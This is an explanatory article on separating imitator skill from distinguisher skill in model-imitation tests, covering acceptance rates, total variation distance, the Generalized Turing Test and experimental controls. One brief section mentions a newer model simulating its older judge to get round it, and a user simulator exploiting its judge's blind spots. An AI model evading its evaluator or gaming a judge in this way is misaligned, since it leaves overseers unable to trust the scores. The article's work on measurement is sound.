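# Measuring how well one language model imitates another, apart from how well the imitation is detected

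## The three roles in an imitation test and why one score mixes two skills

An imitation test checks whether one language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply to text, can pass for another. The test has three roles. The target is the model being imitated. The imitator is a model that someone has instructed or trained to write as the target would. The distinguisher reads text from an unnamed participant, or questions it, and decides whether it is the target. The distinguisher can be a person, a language model, or a classifier, which is a statistical program trained on labelled examples to sort texts by their source.

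The simplest score for such a test is the share of verdicts that the distinguisher got right, which depends on the skill of both participants. A share close to one half means the distinguisher did no better than chance, which can result from either a good imitator or a poor distinguisher.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, ran about three thousand test conversations among nine models that were current in the spring of 2026. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a copy of Opus was the distinguisher. Opus asked whether its partner was performing "Claude-ness" more than it normally would. Gemini agreed that it was, and gave one of its own earlier answers, about the smell of ozone and Dostoevsky, as an example of false depth. Opus wrote that this was just what it would expect from a Claude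 model in a reflective mood, but that such a good fit made it more suspicious. It still concluded, wrongly, that its partner was the same model.

One wrong verdict could be luck, so a test needs many conversations, of two kinds. In the first kind, the distinguisher talks to the imitator, and the imitator's acceptance rate is the share of these conversations that end in the verdict "this is the target". In the second kind, the distinguisher talks to a real copy of the target, and the genuine-target acceptance rate is the share that end in the same verdict. When the distinguisher is itself a copy of the target, as Opus was, this is usually called self-recognition. Opus accepted Gemini's imitation in 18 of 40 conversations and real copies of itself in 39 of 40.

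Accuracy follows from these two rates. Write g for the genuine-target acceptance rate and a for the imitator's acceptance rate. If both kinds of conversation are equally likely, then

accuracy = ½g + ½(1 − a) = ½ + ½(g − a).

The term ½(g − a) is the distinguishing advantage, the amount by which the distinguisher's accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. For Opus against Gemini, it is about 26 percentage points, giving an accuracy of 76%.

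Neither rate means much without the other. When Opus imitated OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a copy of GPT-5.4 as distinguisher, it was accepted in 1 of 40 conversations. That rate doesn't show on its own that the imitation was poor, because GPT-5.4 accepted real copies of itself in only 7 of 39. The distinguisher rejected nearly every candidate, real or imitated, and its accuracy was about 58%.

### Turing's game, and a model as the target

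In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game for three people. An interrogator, sitting apart from a man and a woman, sends both of them typed questions and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

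Turing's question included a baseline for the judge, because the rounds between a man and a woman show how often the interrogator goes wrong when no machine is playing. His better-known forecast has no such baseline. He expected that in about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. That figure depends on the machine, the judge and the time allowed. The length of the conversation alone can matter a good deal. In a side experiment with smaller samples, Mitropolsky and colleagues limited the number of turns, and Opus's success at detecting Gemini's imitation rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more.

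In the machine version of Turing's game, the imitator was a machine, and the target and the judge were human. Turing also briefly considered a machine as the target. He wrote that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, given a new program for each machine it was to mimic, could imitate that machine so well that the interrogator would be unable to tell the two apart. He also remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would soon be given away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so the ability of one to imitate the other does not imply the reverse.

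With a language model as the target, the experimenter gains a freedom that no human target offers. A person gets tired and remembers the last round. A model will start again from nothing as often as anyone likes, so an experimenter can open a fresh copy for every conversation and pin down the genuine-target acceptance rate as closely as the budget allows. The imitator can have a fresh copy too, a specimen to question before the test begins. (The freedom has a limit, since the company that serves the model may change it between one run and the next.)

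There are also more choices of judge. In the main design of Mitropolsky and colleagues, which they call the Generalized Turing Test, the judge is a copy of the target. This seems the natural counterpart of people judging who is a person, though GPT-5.4's 7 acceptances out of 39 show that a model can be the target and still fail to recognise it. In another variant the judge is some other model, and the same imitator's results varied widely between judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted GPT-5.4's imitations of various models 87% of the time, Opus accepted them 66% of the time, and Gemini never did. The sets of targets differed slightly, because no judge's score included imitations of the judge itself, but that hardly explains a gap of this size. Gemini's score of zero doesn't prove that it is good at detecting imitations, because a judge that rejected every candidate would also score zero.

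Classifiers are the remaining option. They ask no questions and work on finished text, usually a great deal of it.

### How different tests arrive at 50%

Suppose each of two distinguishers holds 100 conversations with the target and 100 with an imitator. The counts in this table are invented. The skilled distinguisher recognises the target in 95 of 100 conversations and rejects a poor imitation equally often. The other distinguisher decides by tossing a coin.

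| | Skilled distinguisher | Distinguisher that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect imitator** | Accepts 95 targets and 95 imitations: accuracy 50% | Accepts 50 targets and 50 imitations: accuracy 50% |
| **Poor imitator** | Accepts 95 targets and 5 imitations: accuracy 95% | Accepts 50 targets and 50 imitations: accuracy 50% |

Accuracy is 50% in three of the four combinations of imitator and distinguisher. Even a skilled distinguisher can't tell a perfect imitator from the original, and one that guesses at random scores 50% against any imitator.

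You can identify the coin-tosser from the two acceptance rates, because they will be about 50 and 50 rather than 95 and 95. But a distinguisher that answers "target" to almost everything will also produce about 95 and 95, and such distinguishers exist. The following counts come from the main experiment of Mitropolsky and colleagues, where each distinguisher is a copy of the target. The accuracy figures give both kinds of conversation equal weight.

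| Target and distinguisher | Imitator | Real copies accepted | Imitations accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ministral 8B | 39 of 40 | 0 of 25 | 99% |
| Ministral 8B | Qwen3 32B | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 54% |

Opus judging GPT-5.4 and Ministral judging Qwen gave nearly the same counts, but the two results mean different things. Opus rejected every imitation by Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral. Opus could evidently detect a bad imitation of itself, so its failure to detect GPT-5.4 is some evidence that GPT-5.4 imitates it well. Ministral averaged 51% accuracy as a distinguisher against all eight imitators. Since it accepted every real copy of itself, that average implies that it rejected only about 2% of imitations. Its verdicts therefore don't show whether Qwen, a model from Alibaba,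 imitated it well or badly.

Even the result for GPT-5.4 holds only for that distinguisher under those instructions. In a repeat with reworded instructions for both participants, Opus rejected 3 of GPT-5.4's 20 imitations. The results changed more when Mitropolsky and colleagues kept the imitator's instructions the same but told the distinguisher to ignore style and identity and judge by substantive tasks such as mathematics or planning. Opus's acceptance of Qwen rose from 1 in 25 to 18 in 25, and it still accepted every real copy of itself. Qwen had not become a better imitator, though its replies did change because Opus asked different questions. The comparison therefore isn't perfectly clean, but it comes close to showing one imitator with two very different scores.

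The same confusion affects tests in which the target is a person. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure of encoding, where the text contains no information about its source, from a failure of readout, where the text contains that information but the judge misses it. They collected answers to short stories about topics such as deception and irony, some from people and some from GPT-5, and showed judges one of each. When asked to identify the AI's answer, human judges had a sensitivity of 0.77, where zero means no ability to tell the two sources apart. GPT-5 as judge had a sensitivity of 2.09. A simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. The text therefore contained evidence of its source, and the human judges did poorly in large part because they missed it.

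A weak distinguisher can still make few false accusations or give consistent verdicts. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies compared ways of checking whether a paid service really runs the model it advertises. Adapted versions of two earlier methods almost never accused an honest service in short-reply tests, but their detection rate for a service that answered one request in ten with a cheaper model was 0.00. The researchers wrote, "Validity is easy to obtain by flagging nothing". *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 language models as graders, found that models with high consistency on repeated trials often had a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. In all 21, raw agreement overstated the ability to discriminate beyond chance by 33 to 41 percentage points.

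A score of 50% is more informative when the classifier is known to succeed at other comparisons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantised version, a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7% for every model and classifier they tried. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between different models and around 80% between larger and smaller models of one series. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the compressed model's text is very close to the original's, though they may still differ in ways too small for these classifiers to detect.

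### Who needs the two skills apart, and the order of work

The LessWrong post *Can a stronger model fake being a weaker one?* points out that evaluators increasingly use older models to judge newer ones. These evaluators need to know both whether the newer model can simulate its judge well enough to get round it and whether the judge would notice. Auditors who check which model a service runs need to know whether a service passed because it runs the right model or because the check is weak. This is a practical concern, because 11 of the 24 endpoints that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited in *Real Money, Fake Models* failed a fingerprint test of identity. Builders of simulated users train a model to write like a particular person, and often let another model score the likeness. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the simulator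 may learn to exploit that judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human.

For any of them, a sound test goes through the following steps in order.

1. State the claim. "GPT-5.4 can pass for Opus" is incomplete until it names the distinguisher, the length of the conversation and the largest advantage that still counts as passing.
2. Set the controls. The distinguisher should meet real targets as well as imitations, under the same conditions, and at least one imitation bad enough that any competent distinguisher would reject it. Ministral served that purpose for Opus.
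3. Score the verdicts. Report both acceptance rates with their counts, and separate the distinguisher's ability to tell target from imitator from any general leaning towards one answer.
4. Measure the text. A classifier with plenty of examples from both sources gives an idea of how much evidence there was to find, whether or not the distinguisher found it.
5. Measure each participant. Compare the imitator's output with the target's directly, with no judge in between. Try the distinguisher on pairs of models that differ by a known amount, and if the budget allows, have several distinguishers judge the same imitators.
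6. Interpret. A small advantage speaks for the imitator only if the distinguisher has caught differences of similar size before, and only for the kinds of conversation that the test included.

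## Deciding what "indistinguishable" should mean

The first step in a sound test is to state the claim, and "indistinguishable" can refer to claims of very different strength. The weakest is about one named distinguisher, for example that Opus does no better than chance at telling GPT-5.4's text from its own. A stronger claim covers every distinguisher within a stated budget, such as every program below a certain size that reads no more than 500 words. The strongest covers every possible test, including those nobody has thought of and those that would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

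Watermarks show how much the last two claims can differ. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text to recognise it later. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, calls a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the secret key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if the program chooses each question based on earlier answers. The two models do differ, because anyone with the key can pick out the watermarked text. A tester with unlimited time could find the difference by trying every key, but a tester within the budget couldn't.

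Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that a large enough recurrent neural network, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), produces output nearly indistinguishable from its training text. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one token at a time. Here the trained network is the imitator, and the source of its training text is the target. The result holds for any distinguisher that is itself a recurrent network of limited size and running time and that examines at most k tokens in a row. If such a distinguisher could tell the two apart, making the continuations it flags less likely would improve the model's predictions. Therefore, no such distinguisher exists for a model that can't be improved in this way.

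A definition of "indistinguishable" has to state how much computation the distinguisher may use, because checking a text can take much less computation than producing it. Cao and Vempala mention texts that begin "The prime factors of" followed by a very long number. Beyond some length, a model that writes one token after another can't finish these texts correctly, but a distinguisher only has to multiply the given factors together to check them.

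### The best possible test of one answer

Fix a question. Let P(x) be the probability that the target answers it with the text x, and Q(x) the probability that the imitator does. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is 0 if both models give every answer equally often, and 1 if they have no answer in common. It is also the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers, which is how *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) defines it.

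This second form explains why TV limits every distinguisher. A distinguisher that reads one answer accepts some set of answers as the target's. The genuine-target acceptance rate g is the probability that the target's answer falls in that set, and the imitator's acceptance rate a is the probability that the imitator's answer does. The gap g − a therefore can't exceed TV, and the distinguishing advantage, which is half the gap, can't exceed ½TV.

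One distinguisher reaches this limit. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the derivation for human and AI text, and it works equally well for two models. Suppose target and imitator are equally likely and the distinguisher knows both P and Q. On seeing x, it should choose whichever source gives x the higher probability. It is then right with probability

½ Σ max{P(x), Q(x)}.

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference, so max{P, Q} = ½(P + Q + |P − Q|). P and Q each sum to 1, and Σ |P − Q| is 2TV. Hence

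best accuracy = ½ · ½(1 + 1 + 2TV) = ½ + ½TV.

Statisticians call this rule the likelihood-ratio test because it compares the ratio P(x)/Q(x) with 1. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that no detector can do better on the same evidence.

Nobody knows P and Q exactly for whole answers, so real distinguishers usually fall short of the limit, and their results give only a lower bound on the difference. Sampling error aside, an accuracy of 60% means TV is at least 0.2, while an accuracy of 50% is compatible with any TV from 0 to 1.

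A judge can miss most of a large difference between an imitation and the original. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) compared 100 news headlines by people with 100 by a model set to favour its most probable words. Twenty crowd workers rated how typical each headline was. A classifier that used only the average ratings was about 54% accurate at telling the two sets apart. Adding the probability that the model assigned to each headline raised its accuracy to 87%. The model's headlines looked fine one at a time, but they were less varied than the human ones. In the extreme case, an imitator could give the same perfectly typical answer every time, and a judge who saw only one answer and didn't know that it was always the same would have no reason to reject it.

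Different authors report the same distance on different scales. In cryptography, "advantage" usually means the full difference between the two acceptance rates, which is twice the distinguishing advantage used here. *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography* (Karpman, 2023) uses the term this way. Hashimoto and colleagues report twice the error rate, which falls as the distance grows. Chakraborty and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one.

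| Scale | Value for the best possible test | If TV = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ½ + ½TV | 55% |
| Distinguishing advantage | ½TV | 0.05 |
| Advantage in cryptography | TV | 0.10 |
| Twice the error rate | 1 − TV | 0.90 |
| Area under the ROC curve | at most ½ + TV − ½TV² | 0.595 |

### From one answer to many

Suppose two models differ only in how often they use a certain phrase: the target uses it in 30% of its answers and the imitator in 20%. TV for one answer is 0.1. A distinguisher does best by guessing "target" when the phrase appears and "imitator" when it doesn't, and it will be right 55% of the time.

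With 100 independent answers from the same source, each answer with the phrase multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each answer without the phrase multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The product is above 1 if at least 25 of the answers contain the phrase. This happens in about 89% of batches from the target and about 13% of batches from the imitator, so the accuracy is 88%.

| Independent answers | Best possible accuracy |
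|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 400 | 99% |

The imitator is the same in every row. It is nearly indistinguishable or easy to catch, depending on how much of its output the distinguisher sees. A claim that leaves out the number of answers or turns therefore has no definite meaning.

TV for one answer doesn't determine how many answers are needed to tell the models apart. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number on the order of 1/TV², which would be 100 here, but that figure is best read as the number required for pairs that are harder to tell apart. If the target uses the phrase in 10% of its answers and the imitator never does, TV is again 0.1, but one appearance of the phrase proves that the source is the target, and 20 answers allow 94% accuracy. When the rates are 30% and 20%, 20 answers allow only 70%. The squared Hellinger distance is a better guide.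 It takes the difference between the square roots of each outcome's two probabilities, squares it, and adds up the results. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026), the number of samples needed is proportional to one divided by this distance, up to a constant factor. The distance is nearly eight times larger when the imitator never uses the phrase than in the 30% and 20% case.

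Vallinayagam and colleagues also studied the case where a small share of the samples comes from neither source, as might happen if a service occasionally passed a request to some other model. For some pairs of sources, a slight increase in that share greatly raises the number of samples needed. If the tester designs the test for a share slightly smaller than the true one, the test can fail completely, no matter how many samples there are.

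All of this assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from the same conversation usually aren't. If one model used the phrase in every answer of 30% of its conversations, the other did so in 20%, and neither used it in the rest, the best test would reach only 55% accuracy on 100 answers from one conversation. Adding more text may therefore not improve the best test, though it can't make it worse.

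A distinguisher that asks questions has a further advantage over one that reads finished text, because it can look for places where the models differ. Schnell treats this as a choice of strategy, which is a rule for picking the next question from the exchange so far. Each strategy produces one distribution of complete transcripts for the target and another for the imitator. The best accuracy in a fixed number of rounds is ½ plus half the largest TV between these two distributions that any strategy can produce.

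Lanzenberger and Maurer's *Coupling of Random Systems* gives a way to picture that maximum, and so what the "any test at all" claim means for a conversation. If no strategy, even with unlimited computing power, can push TV above 0.1, the imitator can be thought of as a system that is exactly the target in 90% of runs and something else in the other 10%, with the choice between them made before the first question.

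### The formal definitions of the Generalized Turing Test

In the Generalized Turing Test (GTT), Mitropolsky and colleagues define a relation between two models, A and B. A copy of B acts as distinguisher, and its partner is equally likely to be A, instructed to imitate B, or another copy of B. A passes against B at level ε, written A ≥ B, if the distinguisher identifies its partner correctly with probability at most ½ + ε.

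In the Universal Turing Test, the distinguisher is a third model, D, which decides whether its partner is B or A imitating B. D's accuracy must meet the same condition. Under both definitions, a claim of indistinguishability applies only to one named distinguisher.

The researchers also define statistical imitation, which does not use a distinguisher. A context is everything that comes before a reply. A statistically imitates B at level ε if, for any distribution over contexts, the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over possible replies averages at most ε. The distribution could put all its weight on one context, so the sum must be at most ε, and TV at most ε/2, in every context. This limit applies to one reply at a time, and small differences can build up. With ε = 0.02, TV is at most 0.01 per reply, but over 20 replies it could reach 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, enough for a distinguisher to reach 59%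 accuracy.

No experiment can confirm statistical imitation, because there are infinitely many possible contexts and the models might differ in one that nobody tried. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a model B whose copies all give the same password when asked. An imitator could match B in every other context and still fail completely on this one, and a thousand conversations that never touch on passwords would not reveal the difference. The GTT avoids having to cover every context by letting the distinguisher choose the questions. This makes the test practical, but it can miss differences that those questions don't expose.

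The same example separates the GTT from its version with a specimen, in which the imitator may question a copy of B beforehand. The imitator passes perfectly if it can ask the copy for the password, but without the specimen it fails at every ε below one half. A model that passes without a specimen should also pass with one, since it could ignore the specimen. That holds only if the extra information does no harm, and in the experiments it hurt some models' performance.

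### Chains of imitation

If A can imitate B and B can imitate C, it seems that A should be able to imitate C. For statistical imitation this is easy to prove. In any context, the difference between A and C is at most the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so if A imitates B to within ε₁ and B imitates C to within ε₂, then A imitates C to within ε₁ + ε₂. The proof uses the same symbol for A whether A is told to imitate B or C, so strictly it shows that A can imitate B imitating C. LibreTexts' *Indistinguishability* explains that budgeted claims in cryptography chain in a similar way because every link is tested against the same class of distinguishers.

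In the GTT, the distinguisher changes from link to link. Suppose A replies "OK" to everything, B accepts every candidate, as Ministral nearly did, and B also imitates C, a sharp judge, very well. Then A passes against B and B passes against C, but C rejects A. Under statistical imitation, A would already fail at the first link, because a program that only says "OK" doesn't write like B.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the GTT does chain under extra conditions, which mostly serve to bring C's judgement into the game between A and B:

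- When B is the distinguisher, it must sometimes, with probability at least ζ, tell its partner to imitate C and then judge the result as C would.
- B's imitation of C as a judge must be statistically close to the real C, within γ.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, A must do no worse when told directly to imitate C than when told to imitate B imitating C.
- In the games where B doesn't bring up C, it must do at least as well as guessing.

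If A passes against B at level α and B passes against C at level β, then A passes against C at level

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

We divide by ζ because B might detect A only in the rare games where it brings up C, so its advantage could be small overall but large in those games. To guarantee ε = 0.1 by the researchers' recipe, ζ must be at least 0.1 and α at most 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, which is far too small to measure with 40 conversations. The researchers don't claim that current models meet these conditions. The condition on ζ looks especially unlikely to hold, because a model has little reason to start a second imitation game inside the one it is playing.

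The analysis is simpler with an outside distinguisher, because D stays the same throughout, although the question it must answer still changes from "is this B?" to "is this C?". The chain holds if D uses the same line of questioning for both with high probability ζ and some smaller assumptions are met. The level is then ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β. The first term is about half a percentage point at ζ = 0.99, but it rises to one half at ζ = 0.5, which makes the bound useless.

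In the experiments, just under 60% of two-step chains held when ε was 0. The share rose towards 100% as ε approached one half, but at one half every model passes against every other, so the relation is uninformative. Ranking models by which can imitate which therefore requires testing each pair directly.

### Counting the interaction

The idea of tying a verdict to the amount of questioning behind it predates current language models. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, borrowed it from computer science, where an interactive proof is an exchange in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true, with a known chance of error that shrinks with each round. In one of his examples, the verifier wants to know whether two large networks of points and lines really differ or are the same network with the points relabelled. She secretly picks one, shuffles its labels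 and asks the prover which one it was. If the two are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of being right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. The prover here is like a distinguisher that has to show it can tell two things apart.

Shieber argued by analogy that a Turing test can establish a general ability to converse. If a machine could respond sensibly to less than half of all possible sequences of questions, the probability that it would respond sensibly to at least 75% of k sequences drawn at random would be below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for k = 100. This avoids the problem of infinitely many contexts, but the conclusion is weaker because it only limits the share of contexts in which the machine fails. A single password question can be a vanishingly small share of all contexts.

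Shieber also worked out how long a test must be to rule out cheating by a machine that the philosopher Ned Block had imagined, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. The storage it needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimated that the universe could hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which the machine would use up after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even if that estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a test of about 800 words would be long enough to rule the machine out.

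Whether a machine passes can also depend on what else it is connected to. Shieber recalls Block's story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Similarly, an imitator that could consult a specimen during the test could pass along the distinguisher's questions and return the specimen's answers, so Mitropolsky and colleagues allow consultation only before the test.

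They too make the permitted advantage depend on the number of rounds. More rounds with the specimen should help the imitator, and more rounds with the candidate should help the distinguisher, as happened when Opus judged Gemini. A participant could pack twenty questions into one message, so the researchers suggest limiting message length as well. A complete claim would be, for example, that without a specimen, GPT-5.4 keeps Opus's distinguishing advantage below 5 percentage points in conversations of up to ten turns, with at most 200 words per message.

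## Setting up a fair comparison and its controls

Once the claim is fixed, the experimenter has to rule out other explanations for the result, using a control for each. If a distinguisher rejects Gemini's imitation of Opus, Gemini may be a poor imitator. But the imitation may also have failed because Gemini was given instructions that the real Opus was not, ran out of space in the middle of a reply, or had not been shown any of Opus's writing.

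### Reference conditions

A model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice, so the first thing to measure is how much the target differs from itself. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, gave ten models 110 questions with two options each, such as whether a headline should have a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. They asked each question several times and recorded how often a model chose each option. Their fidelity score compares two such records. It is 1 if the frequencies match on every question, and 0 if one model always chose the option that the other always rejected. (Technically, it is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.)

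The researchers wanted to know whether giving one model's written description of itself to a second model as instructions would make the second model choose the way the first does. Answering this required most of the reference conditions of an imitation test.

| Who answers | Instructions | Average fidelity to the target's normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target, second run | Generic assistant prompt | 0.979 |
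| Target | None | 0.960 |
| Target | 529 words about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| Target | Its own description of itself | 0.918 |
| Another model | Generic assistant prompt | 0.892 |
| Another model | The target's description of itself | 0.875 |

The first row gives the highest score an imitator can realistically be expected to reach. Expecting a score of 1 would count random variation as the imitator's error, even though the target varies too.

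The fifth row, where the other model answers normally, is just as important. A score of 0.875 looks like a good imitation until you see that the same models scored 0.892 without trying. On average, the description moved them slightly away from the target. One way to put this on a readable scale is

(score − normal score) / (target's repeat score − normal score),

which is 0 if the instruction achieved nothing and 1 if the imitator came as close to the target as the target comes to itself. Here it is about −0.2.

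Without this control, models that were already alike would be scored as good imitators of each other. Two of the ten models, Hermes 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, share the same base model and differ only in their later training. With descriptions, they scored higher than unrelated pairs, but they had started at 0.915, and the 500-word descriptions moved them further apart. Similarly, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models asked which company's model had written a text usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. If someone told Kimi to imitate Claude and a judge accepted the result, the instruction might have made no difference.

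The target should also be told to imitate itself. In the GTT, the imitator is told that a distinguisher will interrogate it and that it must convince the distinguisher that they are the same model. This instruction alone could change how any model writes. Gemini, while posing as Opus, wrote that knowing about the test was "absolutely making me perform for you". If the real targets have no such instruction, the distinguisher may be detecting the instruction's effects rather than differences between the models. Mitropolsky and colleagues note that a model can be expected to pass against itself only if telling it to act as itself doesn't substantially change its behaviour.

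That condition can fail. In the table, reading its own description lowered the target's fidelity about twice as much as reading unrelated prose did. Grok 4.3's fidelity fell to 0.843 with its own description but stayed at 0.968 with the text about ocean currents. If distinguishers reject a target that is imitating itself about as often as they reject the imitator, they are probably detecting the instruction's effect on both.

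*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) separates the same two effects in another way. The researchers told every model to adopt the same persona, a pirate or a scientist, and measured how uncertain each model was about what came next as it read. Models were less uncertain when they read their own text than when they read another model's text in the same persona. The researchers then kept to one model, Llama 3.1 70B, and varied the persona. Uncertainty rose when the persona that wrote the text differed from the one that read it. Both the source and the instruction therefore leave traces, and a test that changes both at once can't tell which one the distinguisher noticed. (Another useful condition is to name a different target, which checks whether the imitator's output depends on the name at all.)

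Older work sometimes used a second training run as the reference. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained translation models to copy other translation models. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared words and phrases. Two German-to-English models with the same design and training data, but different random starting values, scored only 62.1 against each other. Models trained on the target's own translations reached about 70, and even an imitator with a different design, trained on different sentences, scored 63.2. The 62.1 is therefore a baseline for how alike two systems become when neither learns from the other, not a ceiling. An imitator that beats it has probably learned something particular to the target.

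### Giving both sources the same conditions

The target and imitator should differ only in which model is writing, and the first thing to control is the service that supplies the models. Babu and colleagues obtained the same version of a model from two providers and found that its most frequent answers matched on only 92.5% of questions. In another case agreement was 85%, and they found that one server was supplying an older version of a Mistral model under a name that gave no version number. If the specimen or the distinguisher had come from that server, it would have been a different model from the target. All copies of the target should therefore come through the same service, with the exact version specified.

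Model settings can also affect the comparison. Mitropolsky and colleagues sent every request through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They put the instructions in ordinary user messages because providers may handle hidden system messages differently. They left reasoning effort and temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, at their defaults. Their results therefore describe the models as the public gets them, and some of the differences between models may come from their default settings. A length limit can also leave a model with no room to answer. In the experiment by Babu and colleagues, hidden reasoning used up GLM-4.5-Air's length allowance in about 7% of its main runs, and the model returned nothing. In an imitation test, a blank reply would reveal the imitator without showing how well it imitates.

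When the distinguisher judges finished texts, both sources can answer the same prompts. In a conversation, the distinguisher chooses each question based on earlier answers, so no two conversations match. A partial remedy is to ask fresh copies of both models the questions from a completed conversation and compare their answers.

**Quality and correctness.** A distinguisher that is a copy of the target may claim whichever text is better as its own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed models two answers to the same task and asked which was theirs. In a separate run, they asked which was better. Across models, how often a model rated its own answer as better explained 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition accuracy, depending on the kind of task. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly when the other answer came from a much weaker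 model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. An experimenter could mistake the first result for skill at detection and the second for excellent imitation, when both came from a preference for good answers.

Differences in quality didn't fully explain the judges' accuracy. When the researchers estimated accuracy for two models with equal scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, 21 of 23 judges were above chance. They also tried keeping only pairs within 20 Arena points of each other, but that left too few samples for a firm answer. They did not control for correctness or length.

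The simplest way to match correctness is to keep only the questions that both models answered correctly. But a target's mistakes are part of its behaviour. If the target often makes errors in long multiplications and the imitator never does, dropping those questions hides a failure of imitation. It is better to report the result on all questions to show whether the imitator can pass as the target, and the result on matched questions to check whether anything besides correctness distinguishes them.

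**Length and formatting.** According to *Style, Not Self* (2026), earlier researchers found that Llama 3 8B largely lost its ability to recognise its own text once they equalised the lengths, so it had apparently relied on how much each model wrote. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a stricter control, in which the researchers converted summaries to lower case, removed punctuation and matched lengths. Their classifiers, which read a model's internal activity rather than its answers, still worked well. Both results can hold, since a model can carry information internally that it doesn't use when it answers.

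To check a single suspected cue, you can change it and count how many verdicts change. Desai and colleagues worried that judges were using dates to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text, so they replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. Three leading models each changed at most four verdicts on either of the two questions they answered, about as many as when the researchers repeated the same prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 verdicts on who had come up with the ideas. The repeat run is needed because even four changes might otherwise look like an effect of the dates.

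Whether a model is reached through a website or by a program also affects whether it is told its name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden instructions in ChatGPT's web interface begin by stating that the model is ChatGPT, and that giving models an identity strongly affected which model they favoured. A target might therefore introduce itself by name when reached through a website but not when reached by a program. In finished texts, the experimenter can replace every model and company name with the same neutral word.

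In a conversation, the distinguisher has to be told not to ask about its partner's identity. In the GTT variant that ruled out style and identity, Mitropolsky and colleagues forbade questions about the partner's name, maker, hidden instructions, training data and knowledge cutoff. Such a ban can change the result a great deal, as the rise in Opus's acceptance of Qwen showed. When the researchers also asked for the hardest questions that the distinguisher could check itself, Opus's detections of Qwen recovered from 7 to 15 of 25. With Gemini as distinguisher, detections of Qwen fell from 25 under the original instructions to 22 under the ban and 15 with the harder questions, so the request for harder questions seems to have made Gemini's judgement worse. Because a ban on names and style also changes the test in other ways, results need to be reported both with and without it.

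Many models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice on 78% of questions when Babu and colleagues reversed the options, so most of its apparent preferences reflected the order of the options. St. Amand and colleagues presented each pair of texts in both orders. For single texts, they swapped which of two answer words meant "mine". The GTT instructions always used 1 for "same model" and 0 for "different model", so a bias toward either digit would look like a judgment about authorship.

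The order of options can also distort the imitator's side of a test. Babu and colleagues gave models lists of the target's past choices, always naming the chosen option first. The models then picked the first option in 63% of new questions, compared with 50% under the generic prompt, and their fidelity to the target fell by 0.06 to 0.09. After the researchers randomised the order and replaced some unreliable questions, the loss shrank to 0.008, which could have been due to chance.

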